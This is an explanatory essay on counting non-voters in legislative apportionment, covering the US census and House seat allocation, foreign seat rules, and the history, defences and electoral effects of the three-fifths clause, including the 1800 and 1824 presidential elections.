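# Counting people who cannot vote: apportionment from the three-fifths clause to prisons and digital minds

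## What does it mean to be counted without having a vote?

Apportionment divides a fixed number of legislative seats among states or other units, usually in proportion to population. The people counted for this purpose form the apportionment base, which usually includes many who cannot vote. Children are the largest such group in almost any democracy. Many countries also include resident foreigners, and the United States has at different times included enslaved people, women before they won the vote, and prisoners. All of these people are counted non-voters, meaning that they help determine how many seats a place gets but cannot vote on who fills them.

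### From the census to a seat

In the United States the process starts with the census, a count of the whole population that the Constitution requires every ten years. Its first use is to divide the 435 seats of the House of Representatives among the 50 states. The Congressional Research Service's *Apportionment and Redistricting Process for the U.S. House of Representatives* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the method. Every state receives one seat. The remaining 385 are assigned one at a time, each to the state with the highest current "priority value", which is the state's population divided by √(n(n+1)), where n is the number of seats it already has. A state's priority value falls each time it wins a seat, so the next seat tends to go to another state.

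Congress has held the House at 435 seats for about a century, so one state can gain a seat only when another loses one. After the 2020 census, Texas gained two seats and five other states gained one each, while seven states, including California and New York, lost one each. The average seat represented 761,169 people. Because no state can have a fraction of a seat or fewer than one, the average by state ranged from 542,704 in Montana to 990,837 in Delaware.

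The next step is districting, which means drawing the boundaries of the areas that each elect a representative. This is mostly left to the states. After the 2020 census, the legislature drew the congressional map in 33 of the 44 states that have more than one district, and a commission had the main responsibility in the other 11. Districts within a state must hold roughly equal numbers of people, a standard the Supreme Court derived from the principle of "one person, one vote". States normally redraw their maps once a decade, but lawmakers in some states redrew theirs in 2025 and 2026, or announced an interest in doing so.

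Apportionment uses only state totals, but mapmakers draw districts from counts for individual census blocks. Recording someone in the wrong state can therefore affect how many seats each state gets. If the census has the right state but the wrong town, the state's total doesn't change, but the district containing that town reaches its required population sooner.

### Who is in the count, and who may vote

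The census counts citizens and noncitizens of all ages, including newborns, whether or not they are registered or eligible to vote, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Public Sector*. The Bureau counts each person at a "usual residence", the place where he or she lives and sleeps most of the time, a rule with large consequences for prisoners. It also adds federal employees stationed overseas, and the dependents who live with them, to the totals of their home states. The 2020 apportionment total of 331,108,434 leaves out the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico because neither has a voting seat in the House, according to the Bureau's *Congressional Apportionment*.

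The Congressional Research Service's *Decennial Census and Apportionment* (2024) describes how the apportionment base has changed. The original Constitution added three-fifths of the enslaved population to the number of free persons and left out "Indians not taxed". The Fourteenth Amendment removed the fraction after the Civil War. The exclusion of untaxed Indians lost its effect in 1940, when the Attorney General ruled that all Indians were subject to taxation. As of August 2024, no apportionment count had left out noncitizens.

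The Constitution's rule for who votes is separate from its rule for who is counted, though both are in Article I, Section 2. People may vote for the House if they may vote for the larger chamber of their state's legislature. The National Constitution Center's *Elections and Voting in the Constitution* describes this as fairly democratic for its day, since it tied federal elections to the most democratic part of each state's government. The rule also let the states decide who could vote. By 1787, according to a commentary on the Constitution from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, states had widely adopted limits on voting by age, residence, property and religion. When delegates at the Constitutional Convention debated who could vote for the House, James Wilson of Pennsylvania remarked that a uniform rule for all the states would be difficult to form. Later amendments barred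 states from denying the vote because of race or sex, or because of age to anyone eighteen or older, but state law still governs much of the rest.

The rules for who is counted and who may vote are separate, so a state can change its electorate without changing its population. States that gave women the vote gained no seats by doing so, because the census already counted women. When a state took the vote away from some of its residents, it kept the seats it had because of them, and each remaining vote counted for more. The Fourteenth Amendment created a penalty for taking the vote away, but Congress never imposed it.

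The 2020 apportionment base included roughly 95 million more people than there were voting-age citizens in 2024. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025) reported 174 million registered voters, or 73.6 percent of voting-age citizens, which implies about 236 million voting-age citizens, compared with 331 million people in the 2020 base. The comparison is crude because the counts are four years apart and the 2024 survey did not cover people in institutions such as prisons. Children make up most of the difference, and adult noncitizens account for most of the rest. Elizabeth Cohen's *Dilemmas of Representation, Citizenship, and Semi-Citizenship* (2014) cites a census estimate that 23.5 percent of the population was under eighteen. A smaller group consists of citizens who have lost the vote through a criminal conviction. The Sentencing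 Project's *Locked Out 2024* (2024) estimated that 4 million people, or 1.7 percent of the voting-age population, had lost the vote this way under laws in 48 states.

A smaller number of people can vote without being counted. Private citizens living abroad may be eligible to vote, but they are in no state's apportionment total, so they don't affect how many seats a state gets. The University of Florida Election Lab's *2024 General Election Turnout* estimates how many people could vote in 2024 by starting from all adult residents, subtracting noncitizens and people whom state law bars because of a felony, and adding eligible voters living overseas. It adds overseas voters only to the national figure because there is no reliable way to assign them to states.

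Countries differ in whom they count when they allocate seats. The *Report on Constituency Delineation and Seat Allocation* (2017) by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, found that population was the most common basis, used in Germany, France, Italy and Brazil. Sweden, Hungary, Latvia and Ukraine used the number of voters, and Austria allocated seats in its Federal Council by the number of nationals in each province. Counting everyone favours places with many foreign residents, mainly cities, while counting resident nationals of all ages favours places with young populations. There is also a long-running dispute in American law over whether districts should hold equal numbers of people or of voters.

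Norway had the oddest rule in the survey. It gave each constituency one point for every inhabitant and 1.8 points for every square kilometre of land, then divided the seats according to the points. Land has no interests to represent. Its points add to the representation of the people who live and vote there, so a sparsely settled constituency gets more members than it would by population alone.

### What a counted non-voter adds to a vote

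A short formula covers all of these rules. Take a place with V voters and C counted non-voters, and let each non-voter enter the count with a weight w, where 0 means that the person does not count and 1 means that the person counts in full. The counted population is V + wC. If every q counted people bring one seat, then

seats = (V + wC) / q

and, dividing by the number of voters,

each voter's share of a seat = (1 + w × C/V) / q.

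Since w and q are the same everywhere, voters' shares of a seat differ between places only because of C/V, the number of counted non-voters for each voter. If two places have the same ratio, their voters have equal shares for any w. If the ratios differ, voters in the place with the higher ratio have the larger share, and their advantage grows with w. Children are spread fairly evenly across the country, so counting them moves few seats, while counting a group concentrated in a few places can move many.

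Suppose that two states have 100,000 free people each, that the second state also holds 100,000 enslaved people, and that every 20,000 counted people bring one seat. The first state gets 5 seats under any rule. The second state's number depends on w:

| Weight of an enslaved person | Counted population of the second state | Its seats | Free people per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 5 | 20,000 |
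| 3/5 | 160,000 | 8 | 12,500 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

Most of the free people in both states would have been women and children, who also could not vote. The comparison still holds as long as both states have equal numbers of them. If one in five free people votes, each state has 20,000 voters. The first state has one seat for every 4,000 voters, and the second has one for every 4,000, 2,500 or 2,000, depending on the rule.

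In the table, the legislature grows as the count grows. In a legislature of fixed size, like the modern House, every seat the second state gains is one the first state loses. If ten seats are allotted by the American method, the second state gets 5 when enslaved people are not counted, 6 when three-fifths of them are counted, and 7 when all of them are.

The enslaved people in the second state cannot vote in any of these cases. Doubling the state's delegation adds five members who answer to its free voters, and those five would probably vote to keep slavery if the legislature had to decide. A higher weight therefore benefits slaveholders and, by itself, does nothing for the people they enslave. The enslaved would do best here with a weight of zero, even though counting someone as a whole person sounds like a form of respect. However, the extra weight increases the representation of every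 voter in the state equally, including those who own nobody, and how much it helps slaveholders depends on how far they control the state's politics.

Many measures of fair representation miss this effect. Kennedy-Shaffer (2025), in *One Person, How Many Votes?*, compared each demographic group's share of the population a chamber represents with its share of all residents, so a score of 1 means an exact match. With 2020 census figures, the paper found large distortions in the Senate and almost none in the House, where every group scored between 0.989 and 1.023. Using all residents as the baseline is right for testing whether some states have too many seats for their size, but it treats a counted non-voter as fully represented. The second state in the example would look perfectly fair by this test if its enslaved people counted in full.

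### Counted non-voters and controlled populations

Cohen argues that voting and being represented are separate rights, and that a person can have the second without the first. If so, people who are counted without a vote may not all be in the position of the enslaved people in the example. The argument rests on an old distinction between delegates, who carry out the stated wishes of the voters, and trustees, who look after the interests of everyone in the constituency, including people who didn't or couldn't vote.

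Cohen finds that trusteeship works tolerably well for children, because both their parents and the government have duties towards them. It works to some degree for noncitizens. Her strongest evidence is the 1986 amnesty, which let about three million undocumented and temporary workers become permanent residents, and later apply for citizenship, even though they had no vote to press for it. She finds that it fails people convicted of felonies, citing inhumane prison conditions, wages far below the legal minimum outside prison, and a hunger strike that California prisoners suspended in 2013 without winning any of their demands. She argues that felons fare worse because they have lost the vote, under laws historically tied to keeping Black Americans from power, while children and many noncitizens are on their way to getting it.

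Counted non-voters also differ in whether someone else controls them, and this difference matters more for the arithmetic. A controlled population is a group of counted non-voters whose residence, movement or conduct someone else directs, such as enslaved people or prisoners. The controller is whoever directs them, such as a slaveholder, a state prison system or a firm. Resident noncitizens are generally not a controlled population. If a family from Honduras moves from Ohio to Texas, it is then counted in Texas, but no one in Texas could have ordered the move. A slaveholder could order such a move, and a prison department still can. A controller can therefore raise C in a chosen place. The controller may also profit from keeping people there without a vote, which makes an official who depends on the controller's support a poor trustee for them.

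The line is somewhat blurry. Parents decide where their children live, but the parents live there too, the law obliges them to look after the children's interests, and the arrangement ends when the child grows up. Married women before they had the vote were closer to the line, since the law gave husbands a good deal of authority over them. But their share of the population was similar enough from state to state that counting them did little to favor one state over another. Foreign farm workers whose visas tie them to a single employer are a present-day borderline case.

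Cases differ in who is counted, who votes, who decides where the counted people live, and who gains. A baby born in Houston counts in full, adult citizens in Texas vote, the parents choose the home, and the state's voters gain a very small amount, much as voters elsewhere gain from babies born near them. For an enslaved man in the two-state example under the three-fifths rule, the free voters of his state gain from his presence, and his owner decides where he lives. The owner can also sell him across the state line, which moves three-fifths of a person from one state's count to the other's. At one seat for every 20,000 counted people, selling about 33,000 people across the line would move a whole seat.

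## Why did the US Constitution count three-fifths of enslaved people?

The fraction came from an argument about taxes. Until 1789 the thirteen states were joined under the Articles of Confederation, which gave Congress no power to tax. Congress could only ask each state for a share of the common expenses, and each state had one vote in Congress whatever its size. Counting enslaved people could raise a state's share without giving it more votes, so delegates from the slave states wanted to count as few of them as possible.

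### A rule for sharing a tax bill

The dispute began in the summer of 1776, while Congress was drafting the Articles of Confederation. According to *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*, Samuel Chase of Maryland moved to set each state's tax quota by counting only its white inhabitants. The opposing argument, recorded in Jefferson's *Autobiography*, was that even if people called a slave his master's wealth, free and enslaved labourers were equally the wealth of the state, and both should add to its tax. Benjamin Harrison of Virginia suggested counting two slaves as one freeman. Congress instead based the quotas on the value of land.

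In March 1783 a committee of Congress proposed sharing expenses among the states by population instead of land values. According to CSAC's *Amendment to Share Expenses According to Population* (2024), the three-fifths ratio appeared on 18 March and disappeared two days later, and on 28 March a committee offered one-half. *Elliot's Debates, Volume 5* reproduces the bargaining that followed. Delegates from Massachusetts and Connecticut wanted to rate four slaves as three freemen, while Daniel Carroll of Maryland wanted to rate four as one. John Rutledge of South Carolina would accept two as one, though he thought three as one fairer. Five states voted for a ratio of three slaves to two freemen, five voted against it, and Rhode Island was divided.

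Madison then proposed a ratio of five to three, saying he wanted to prove that his professions of liberality were sincere. Congress accepted the ratio, struck it out the same day, and restored it on 1 April after Alexander Hamilton asked for another vote. Madison thought the delegates who changed their votes had given up hope of a better rate. Eleven states eventually ratified the amendment, but the Articles required all thirteen, so it never took effect.

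In 1783, delegates argued about how much enslaved people produced. Those who wanted a high rate said that enslaved people produced less than free workers but also cost less to feed and clothe, and that the South had a warmer climate and larger exports. Those who wanted a low rate answered that people with no interest in their labour did as little as possible, and that enslaved children started work later than free labourers' children. Three-fifths was a negotiated guess at how much an enslaved person added to a state's ability to pay.

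### From a tax bill to a share of seats

The Constitutional Convention of 1787 planned a House of Representatives in which larger states would have more members, so it needed a way to measure size. On 11 June James Wilson of Pennsylvania, seconded by Charles Pinckney of South Carolina, proposed the three-fifths formula of 1783, which eleven states had already accepted for taxes. Teaching American History's *Debates in the Constitutional Convention* reprints the motion. Counting enslaved people would now give a state more seats as well as possibly higher taxes, and delegates from North and South largely switched sides on whether to count them.

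| State | 1783, sharing a tax bill | 1787, sharing seats |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | Rutledge: one-third is fairest, one-half acceptable | Butler and the Pinckneys: count all |
| Virginia | Lee: less than one-half | Randolph: guarantee at least the 1783 ratio |
| Massachusetts | Higginson, Holten and Osgood: three-quarters | Gerry: three-fifths at the very most |

According to Madison's notes of the Convention, *Wednesday, July 11*, Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts said that southerners had once insisted slaves were much inferior to freemen and now claimed they were equal. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina replied that the northern delegates had made the opposite switch. A few delegates took positions against their state's interest. George Mason of Virginia admitted that a full count would help his state but refused to vote for it because he thought it unjust. William Samuel Johnson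 of Connecticut favoured a full count because he thought population was the best measure of wealth.

Pierce Butler of South Carolina made the main argument for counting enslaved people in full. He said a slave's labour in South Carolina was worth as much as a freeman's in Massachusetts. He argued that states should be represented for this wealth, because wealth paid for the nation's defence and government existed mainly to protect property. Two days later he said more bluntly that the southern states wanted security that nobody would take their slaves from them (Teaching American History, *Friday, July 13*).

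William Paterson of New Jersey objected to counting enslaved people on 9 July. In *Monday, July 9*, Madison has him arguing that a man in Virginia did not get more votes for owning more slaves, so Virginia should not get more votes in Congress for them either. Paterson also argued that a legislature stands in for a meeting of the whole people, which would be too large to hold. Enslaved people would not vote at such a meeting, so they should not add to anyone's representation. Madison replied that the same principle would destroy New Jersey's claim to an equal vote with the large states, which Paterson was defending at the time. Paterson's reasoning would also remove women and children from the count, which he did not propose.

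Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts asked in June why slaves, who were property in the South, should count when northern cattle and horses did not. Wilson, who had proposed the ratio, thought it had no principle behind it. He argued that if slaves were counted as citizens, they should be equal to white citizens, and if they were counted as property, other property should be counted too. But he was willing to accept the ratio as a necessary compromise. In July, Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania made nearly the same argument about whether slaves were being counted as inhabitants or as wealth. Teaching American History's *Wednesday, August 8* records his better-known version, which demands that slaves be made citizens and allowed to vote if they are men. It was part of a longer attack on slavery and the slave trade.

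The historian Patrick Rael concludes in *A Compact for the Good of America?* that North and South each had to argue against their own principles. Northern delegates, several of whom detested slavery, insisted that enslaved people were only property, while delegates who bought and sold them insisted that they belonged in a count of persons. Rael is right about the northerners but slightly oversimplifies the southern position. Butler's case rested on wealth, which was consistent with owning people. Pinckney, by contrast, called the slaves the labourers and "peasants" of the southern states and argued that justice required counting them equally, though he did not propose to make them equal in any other way.

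Butler's side had one answer to the question about cattle and horses. Mason remarked that slaves were property the South held in addition to the kinds common to all the states. But at most, that could justify counting the South's extra wealth, and northern states had extra wealth of their own, in shipping for example, that brought them no seats.

On 11 July the Convention rejected a full count of slaves by seven states to three, and then rejected three-fifths by six to four. South Carolina voted against three-fifths, presumably because it wanted more. The next day William Davie of North Carolina said that his state would never join a union that counted slaves at less than three-fifths. If the northern states meant to leave slaves out, he said, "the business was at an end". Morris answered that Pennsylvania would never accept any representation for slaves, but the state voted for three-fifths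 later that day.

### The tie to direct taxes

The wording had changed. Earlier on 12 July Morris had moved to make taxation proportional to representation, then limited his motion to direct taxes, meaning taxes on people or on property such as land, not duties on imported goods. Madison, in *Thursday, July 12*, recorded that the motion passed without opposition. Wilson then suggested tying representation to taxation and putting the three-fifths ratio in the tax rule. The states would get the same seats, he said, but people would take less offence if slaves entered the rule for representation only indirectly. The combined proposal passed by six states to two, with Massachusetts and South Carolina divided.

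Tying House seats to direct taxes was also supposed to make a larger count expensive. Under the clause, a state with 10 percent of the counted population got about 10 percent of the House and paid 10 percent of any direct tax. Raising the weight on enslaved people (w from the previous section) would raise a slave state's share of both. If Congress wanted $2 million in direct taxes, each extra percentage point would cost the state $20,000. Madison liked this because it would moderate both the delegates who wanted a high weight and those who opposed it. If Congress raised nothing by direct taxes, however, the state would gain the extra seats without paying for them.

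Several delegates expected that. Madison had said on 11 July that revenue would come mainly from duties on trade. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut thought there would probably be no poll tax, and in August Morris, whose motion had tied taxation to representation, called it idle to expect the government to collect direct taxes across so large a country. *The Three-Fifths Clause*, a Heritage Foundation commentary by the law professor Rebecca Zietlow, quotes Morris describing the motion as only a "bridge" over a gulf between the delegates. It also says that his proviso failed, which is hard to reconcile with Madison's record of the vote.

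Congress rarely levied direct taxes. It levied one of $2 million in 1798, three between 1813 and 1816 that totaled $12 million, and one in 1861, when most of the slave states had already seceded. Import duties supplied most federal revenue in the decades between. The 1798 tax came to about 55 cents for each of the roughly 3.6 million people in the 1790 apportionment count, so an enslaved person, counted as three-fifths, added about 33 cents to a state's bill. That person also added to the state's representation in every Congress, whether or not it levied a direct tax, and the additional members could vote on whether to levy one.

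Supporters of the Constitution presented the tax rule to southerners as a discount. An essay addressed to North Carolina, reprinted in *Article 1, Section 9, Clause 4* of The Founders' Constitution, pointed out that a poll tax would tax five slaves only as much as three whites.

### Madison's defence in Federalist 54

The fullest public defence of the clause is *The Federalist 54*, published in a New York newspaper in February 1788 as one of the essays written to win support for the Constitution. Its authorship was once disputed, but the internal evidence points to Madison. He gives most of the argument to an imagined southerner, which lets him present it without fully endorsing it.

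Madison begins with the objection that slaves are property, so they belong in a tax rule and not in a rule about persons. He has a southerner answer that the law treats them as both. It treats them as property because a master can force a slave to work, sell him and beat him. It treats them as persons because it protects a slave's life and limbs, even against his master, and holds him responsible for his own violence. The southerner concludes that the Constitution is right to give slaves a mixed status. But a mixed status does not imply any particular fraction. The slave states' own laws had also created that status, and Madison concedes that if those laws restored the rights they had taken, nobody could refuse the former slaves an equal share of representation.

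The next argument is that northerners were willing to count slaves as people when sharing out taxes, so they could not fairly refuse when sharing out seats. Madison weakened this argument earlier in the essay by saying that the two uses of the count rest on different principles. In representation it stands for the personal rights of the people, and in taxation it is a rough proxy for wealth. A northerner could therefore accept slaves as evidence of a state's wealth without accepting that the state should have more votes because of them.

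The southerner then answers Paterson's objection that the slave states did not count slaves when apportioning their own legislatures. He says the Constitution counts inhabitants and lets each state decide which of them may vote. Every state denied the vote to some inhabitants who were still counted. By that principle, he says, slaves should count in full, and the South was being generous in accepting three-fifths. This is Madison's best argument, and it is still the main argument for counting everyone who lives in a place. But it requires the federal rule to ignore how a state treats its inhabitants, although a few paragraphs earlier the southerner treated state law as the proper test of whether a slave was a person at all. It also treats slaves, a controlled population, like any other people without a vote.

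A few weeks earlier, a Massachusetts writer calling himself "A Republican Federalist" had raised a harder problem in an essay reprinted in The Founders' Constitution as *A Republican Federalist, no. 5*. He argued that if slaves had a right to representation, they were equal to freemen and should be able to vote. If they had no such right, their masters could not get one from them, because slaves "cannot transfer to others what they have not themselves". John Dickinson of Delaware had made a similar point in a note to himself during the Convention, quoted in Dickinson College's *The U.S. Constitution and Slavery* (2021). He wondered what people would say of founding a right to govern freemen on "a power derived from Slaves". Madison's essay does not answer this objection, unless his last argument, that property deserves representation too, is meant as an answer.

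The argument is that government protects property as well as persons. A rich citizen has only one vote but can influence his neighbours, while a rich state cannot influence other states in this way, so its wealth should bring it more members. This is Butler's position again, and it has the same difficulty, since the clause gave seats for one kind of property and no other. Madison had also said at the start of the essay that population was ordinarily a very unfit measure of wealth. He admits that the southerner's reasoning may be "a little strained in some points", but says it reconciles him to the clause.

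Madison ends Federalist No. 54 with an argument of his own about the census. A state would exaggerate its population if the count decided only its seats, and understate it if the count decided only its taxes. Using one count for both would make the two temptations cancel. The reasoning is good and would apply to any count that the places being counted can influence. But it depends on taxes being heavy enough to matter, and because direct taxes were so rare, states had more reason to exaggerate than to understate.

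### Did the clause say that a slave was three-fifths of a person?

In the debates of 1787 and 1788, the three-fifths figure was usually expressed as a ratio, five slaves to three freemen, which compared groups of people or the value of their labour. Many people today say the clause counted each slave as three-fifths of a person, and take the fraction as a measure of how human the founders thought Black people were. The historian Nathaniel Green, in Commonplace's *Not "Three-Fifths of a Person"* (2024), found no one who used that phrase in the debates. Madison came closest, describing the slave as "divested of two fifths of the man".

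The votes are also hard to explain if the fraction was meant to measure enslaved people's humanity. Slaveholders wanted them counted in full, and some of slavery's fiercest critics wanted them not counted at all. The Convention once considered a draft that would have counted three-fifths of everyone who was not white, but under the final clause the count depended on whether a person was free, so free Black people were counted in full.

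The popular reading is partly right about the people who argued over the clause. The ratio originated in claims that enslaved workers were worth less than free ones, and a Virginian who defended it in print wrote that their "natural forces" were inferior. Wilson and Morris both warned that Pennsylvanians would hate being put on a level with slaves. At the Massachusetts ratifying convention, a delegate asked whether five "smart" slaves would equal three white children. Zietlow calls the clause an insult to the dignity of enslaved people whatever the delegates' motives. But a larger fraction would not have helped enslaved people, so the size of the fraction is a poor measure of how badly the Constitution treated them.

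### A limit on slaveholders' power or a gift to it

Historians disagree about whom the compromise favoured. The introduction to Teaching American History's collection of the debates presents it as a limit on southern representation, because southern delegates asked for a full count and got less. The arithmetic also supports this view. A state that freed its slaves would have gained seats if they stayed, since each would then have counted as one instead of three-fifths. But Rael calls the clause an "enormous gift" that no other slaveholding society of the Atlantic gave to its slaveholders. He is wrong to say that the ratio applied only to representation, since it also applied to direct taxes, but these were so rare that the error does little to weaken his case.

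One side compares three-fifths with counting everyone, which makes it a reduction, and the other compares it with counting only free people, which makes it a bonus. Neither alternative had much chance at the Convention, where only South Carolina and Georgia voted for a full count on 12 July and only New Jersey voted in August to restrict the count to free inhabitants. The Convention never tested Davie's threat, but if it was real, refusing to count slaves at all would have meant a union without North Carolina, and perhaps without its neighbours to the south.

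The gift reading is more persuasive on what slaveholders were owed. Under the Articles of Confederation, their slaves had brought them no extra votes in Congress, and according to Madison, no slave state counted slaves when it apportioned seats in its own legislature. Slaves were not in the same position as children or other people without a vote, so a full count is not the neutral starting point.

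Virginia's counties later had the same dispute. According to Constituting America's *Federalist No. 54*, eastern planters at the state's 1829 constitutional convention wanted to count enslaved people in full when apportioning seats, against the interests of western counties that had few. Madison again proposed three-fifths, but this time he could not get the two sides to agree.

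## How much power did the three-fifths clause give slaveholding states?

Virginia had more enslaved people than any other state and gained the most seats from the clause. The 1790 census found 454,983 free people there and about 292,600 slaves. In 1792 Congress gave each state one House member for every 33,000 people counted, ignoring remainders, starting in 1793. Adding three-fifths of the slaves brought Virginia's count to 630,560, enough for 19 seats. Counting only free people would have given it 13 seats, and counting all of its roughly 747,600 people would have given it 22.

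The table repeats the calculation for the whole country, using state figures from Rosin's *The Three-Fifths Rule and the Presidential Elections of 1800 and 1824* (2018) and CSAC's *The Impact of the Three-fifths Clause on Representation*. It counts Delaware, Maryland, Virginia, Kentucky, the Carolinas and Georgia as southern states.

| Rule | Virginia's seats | Southern seats | Northern seats | Southern share of the House |
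|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-fifths | 13 | 34 | 56 | 38% |
| Three-fifths (actual) | 19 | 48 | 57 | 46% |
| Five-fifths | 22 | 54 | 57 | 49% |

The clause also gave the North one seat. New York had 21,324 slaves in 1790, and counting three-fifths of them took the state just past the 330,000 people it needed for a tenth House seat.

### Seats and shares

The three-fifths clause gave the South fourteen more seats than it would have had if enslaved people had not been counted, but that number overstates its gain, because the House would also have been smaller. The South's voting power depended on its share of seats, which the clause raised from 38 to 46 percent. Without counting enslaved people, Congress could still have kept the House at 105 members by giving a seat to about every 28,500 people. The southern states would then have had 40 seats, eight fewer than they had under the clause, and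 their share would still have been 38 percent.

The first House raises the same problem. Rael compares the South's actual 30 seats out of 65 with the 18 out of 44 it would have held if no slaves had been counted. By that comparison, the clause raised the South's share from 41 to 46 percent, a much smaller gain than twelve extra seats suggests. But this probably understates the gain, because his smaller House has nine fewer northern members, although the North had few slaves to lose from its count. Rosin used population estimates from 1783, with one seat for every 35,000 free people, and also got 18 southern seats, but in a House of 53, which is 34 percent. Nobody can settle the exact figure, because the delegates had no census and fixed the first allotment partly by bargaining.

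The advantage carried over to presidential elections because each state has as many electors as it has senators and representatives. Rael calculates that after the 1790 census there was one southern elector for every 20,525 free people and one northern elector for every 25,590. Some of that difference comes from the two electors every state gets for its senators, which favour small states whether or not they had slaves.

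### The election of 1800

Thomas Jefferson beat President John Adams in 1800 by 73 electoral votes to 65. The constitutional scholar Akhil Amar, in *The Inaugural Abraham Lincoln Lecture on Constitutional Law* (2020), says that roughly a dozen of Jefferson's votes existed only because the three-fifths clause counted slaves, and many historians have concluded that Adams would have won without it. The historian William Freehling put Adams's winning margin at 63 to 61. Rael attributes Jefferson's margin to five extra electors from Virginia, but Jefferson would still have won 68 to 65 without them.

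Rosin, an independent scholar, first corrected Freehling's arithmetic. Freehling had overlooked New York's tenth House seat, which brought Jefferson an elector. He had also subtracted electors from Maryland and North Carolina as if each one belonged to a known candidate. Both states chose electors by district, so fewer electors would have meant different districts. Rosin took the boundaries each state had used for that smaller number of congressional districts and added up the 1800 returns inside them. Jefferson would have won Maryland 5 to 3 instead of splitting it 5 to 5, and North Carolina would have split 5 to 5 instead of going to Jefferson 8 to 4. The corrected total was 64 to 59 for Adams.

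Rosin's larger objection is that without slaves in the count, Congress would not have used 33,000 people per seat. It chose that number because it left fewer people in the states' remainders than the alternatives, and the remainders would have been different. The Constitution also set a minimum number of people per seat, and the Convention might have chosen a different one. For most of the summer of 1787 the draft minimum was 40,000, a tenth of the estimated population of Virginia, the largest state. On the last day Nathaniel Gorham proposed 30,000, and George Washington spoke in favour. If slaves had not been counted, Massachusetts would have been the largest state, with an estimated 350,000 people, so Rosin assumes a draft minimum of 35,000 and a last-day reduction to between 25,000 and 30,000.

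| People per seat | Result of the 1800 election under a no-fifths rule |
|---|---|
| 25,000 | Adams wins with 98.9% of simulated maps |
| 26,000 | Adams wins with 98.9% of simulated maps |
| 27,000 | Adams wins, 73 to 70 |
| 28,000 | Jefferson wins, 71 to 70 |
| 29,000 | Tie, 67 to 67 |
| 30,000 | Adams wins with 75.7% of simulated maps, Jefferson with 24.3% |

The simulated maps are for North Carolina, which would have had eleven or thirteen electors at some of these ratios but never drew that many districts. Rosin had a computer draw about 50,000 maps for each number of districts, joining neighbouring counties and keeping every district's free population within 20 percent of the average. The percentages are shares of those maps, not the chances that a real legislature, with its own party interests, would have picked such a map.

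Rosin concludes that the usual claim is at best poorly argued, and he is right that nobody had worked it out properly. But his results still suggest that Adams would probably have won without the clause. Rosin thinks Gorham may have wanted a cut of 10,000, a cut of a quarter, or the round number 30,000. Starting from 35,000, these give 25,000, about 26,000 and 30,000, and Adams is the likely winner in each case. Jefferson wins or ties only at 28,000 and 29,000, which Gorham had no obvious reason to propose. The result at 27,000 is less clear, because Rosin thinks Congress would have moved from there to 28,000 to reduce the remainders.

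Jefferson may still have been the more popular candidate in 1800. In an abstract posted on Legal History Blog (*Maltz on The Presidency, the Electoral College, and the Three-Fifths Clause*, 2009), law professor Earl Maltz disputes that the Electoral College was a proslavery institution or gave southerners an unfair influence over the choice of president. According to Rosin, Maltz points to two large histories of the period that conclude Jefferson would probably have won a direct popular vote. Several states had also changed how they chose electors shortly before the election, and on balance the changes helped Adams. The clause may therefore have cancelled out other distortions in 1800. But however popular Jefferson was, the votes of free southerners counted for more than those of free northerners.

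### The election of 1824

John Quincy Adams wrote in 1804 that the clause had cost his father, John Adams, the presidency. Rosin argues that the younger Adams, the most committed opponent of slavery to become president before Lincoln, owed his own election to the clause.

Four candidates split the electoral vote in 1824. Andrew Jackson won 99 votes, Adams 84, William Crawford of Georgia 41 and Henry Clay of Kentucky 37. Nobody had a majority, so the House of Representatives had to choose among the top three, with one vote for each state's delegation. Clay, the Speaker of the House, had planned to win there, but his fourth-place finish excluded him.

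Most of Crawford's electors came from Virginia and Georgia, where slaves added a lot to the count, while Clay's largest block was the 16 electors of Ohio, where they added nothing. At the ratio Congress used, one seat for every 40,000 people, counting no slaves would have cut Virginia from 24 electors to 18 and left Ohio unchanged, and Clay would have beaten Crawford 35 to 32. Rosin repeated the calculation for ratios from 30,000 to 50,000, settling doubtful points in Crawford's favour, and Clay finished ahead every time by between one and four votes.

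Adams won in the House on the first ballot with 13 of the 24 states, the smallest possible majority. Three of those states, Kentucky, Ohio and Missouri, had given Clay all their electoral votes and would surely have backed him if he had been eligible. Without them, Adams would have been three states short of a majority.

We can only guess what would have happened on later ballots. The historian Robert Remini thought Clay would "unquestionably" have become president. Clay was less sure, and told a friend that even if he came third he would enter the House "so crippled that my election can scarcely be anticipated". A New Hampshire congressman expected Virginia's delegation to turn to Adams after two or three ballots. If the House had never agreed, Vice President-elect John C. Calhoun would have become acting president. Rosin's evidence that Clay would have finished third is better than any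 evidence about 1800, but it doesn't show that Adams would have lost.

### Votes in the House

Historians have also tried to work out which laws passed because of the clause. They usually take a roll call, a vote in which the House recorded each member's choice, and remove the seats the South would not have had without the clause. Since nobody knows which members would have been missing, the simplest assumption is that those members voted in the same proportions as the rest of the South.

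Suppose a bill passed the House of the late 1790s by 53 to 50, with southern members voting 40 to 6 in favour. Removing fourteen southern members, in proportion to how they voted, takes about twelve votes from the winning side and two from the losing side, so the bill fails 41 to 48. If southerners had split 23 to 23, each side would lose seven votes and the bill would still pass. A no-fifths rule therefore reverses a result only if most southerners were on the winning side and the margin was small.

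Rael says scholars have shown that the clause changed the result of more than 55 percent of roll calls in the Sixth Congress (1799–1801), but he names no study and describes no method. His source is probably *Representation of the Antebellum South in the House of Representatives* (Humes, Swift and colleagues, 2002), a book chapter about measuring the clause's effect. The figure is surprisingly high because Federalists had a majority in that House and their main base was New England, so most southern members must often have been on the losing side. For the clause to have changed more than half of all results, southern members would have had to win an unusual number of close votes. Without the underlying calculation, the figure isn't good evidence of how often the clause mattered.

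The historian Leonard Richards's *The Slave Power* instead examines a few major sectional disputes. Northerners used the term "Slave Power" to express their belief that slaveholders controlled the federal government, which most historians had dismissed since the 1920s but Richards takes seriously. According to a summary on CivilWarTalk, a history forum, he found that slave states had on average one-third more House members than their free population warranted. Old Hickory's Weblog (2007), a history blog, lists the disputes he examined, including Missouri, Indian removal in 1830, the "gag rules" against antislavery petitions, the annexation of Texas, and the Wilmot Proviso, a proposal to ban slavery in land taken from Mexico.

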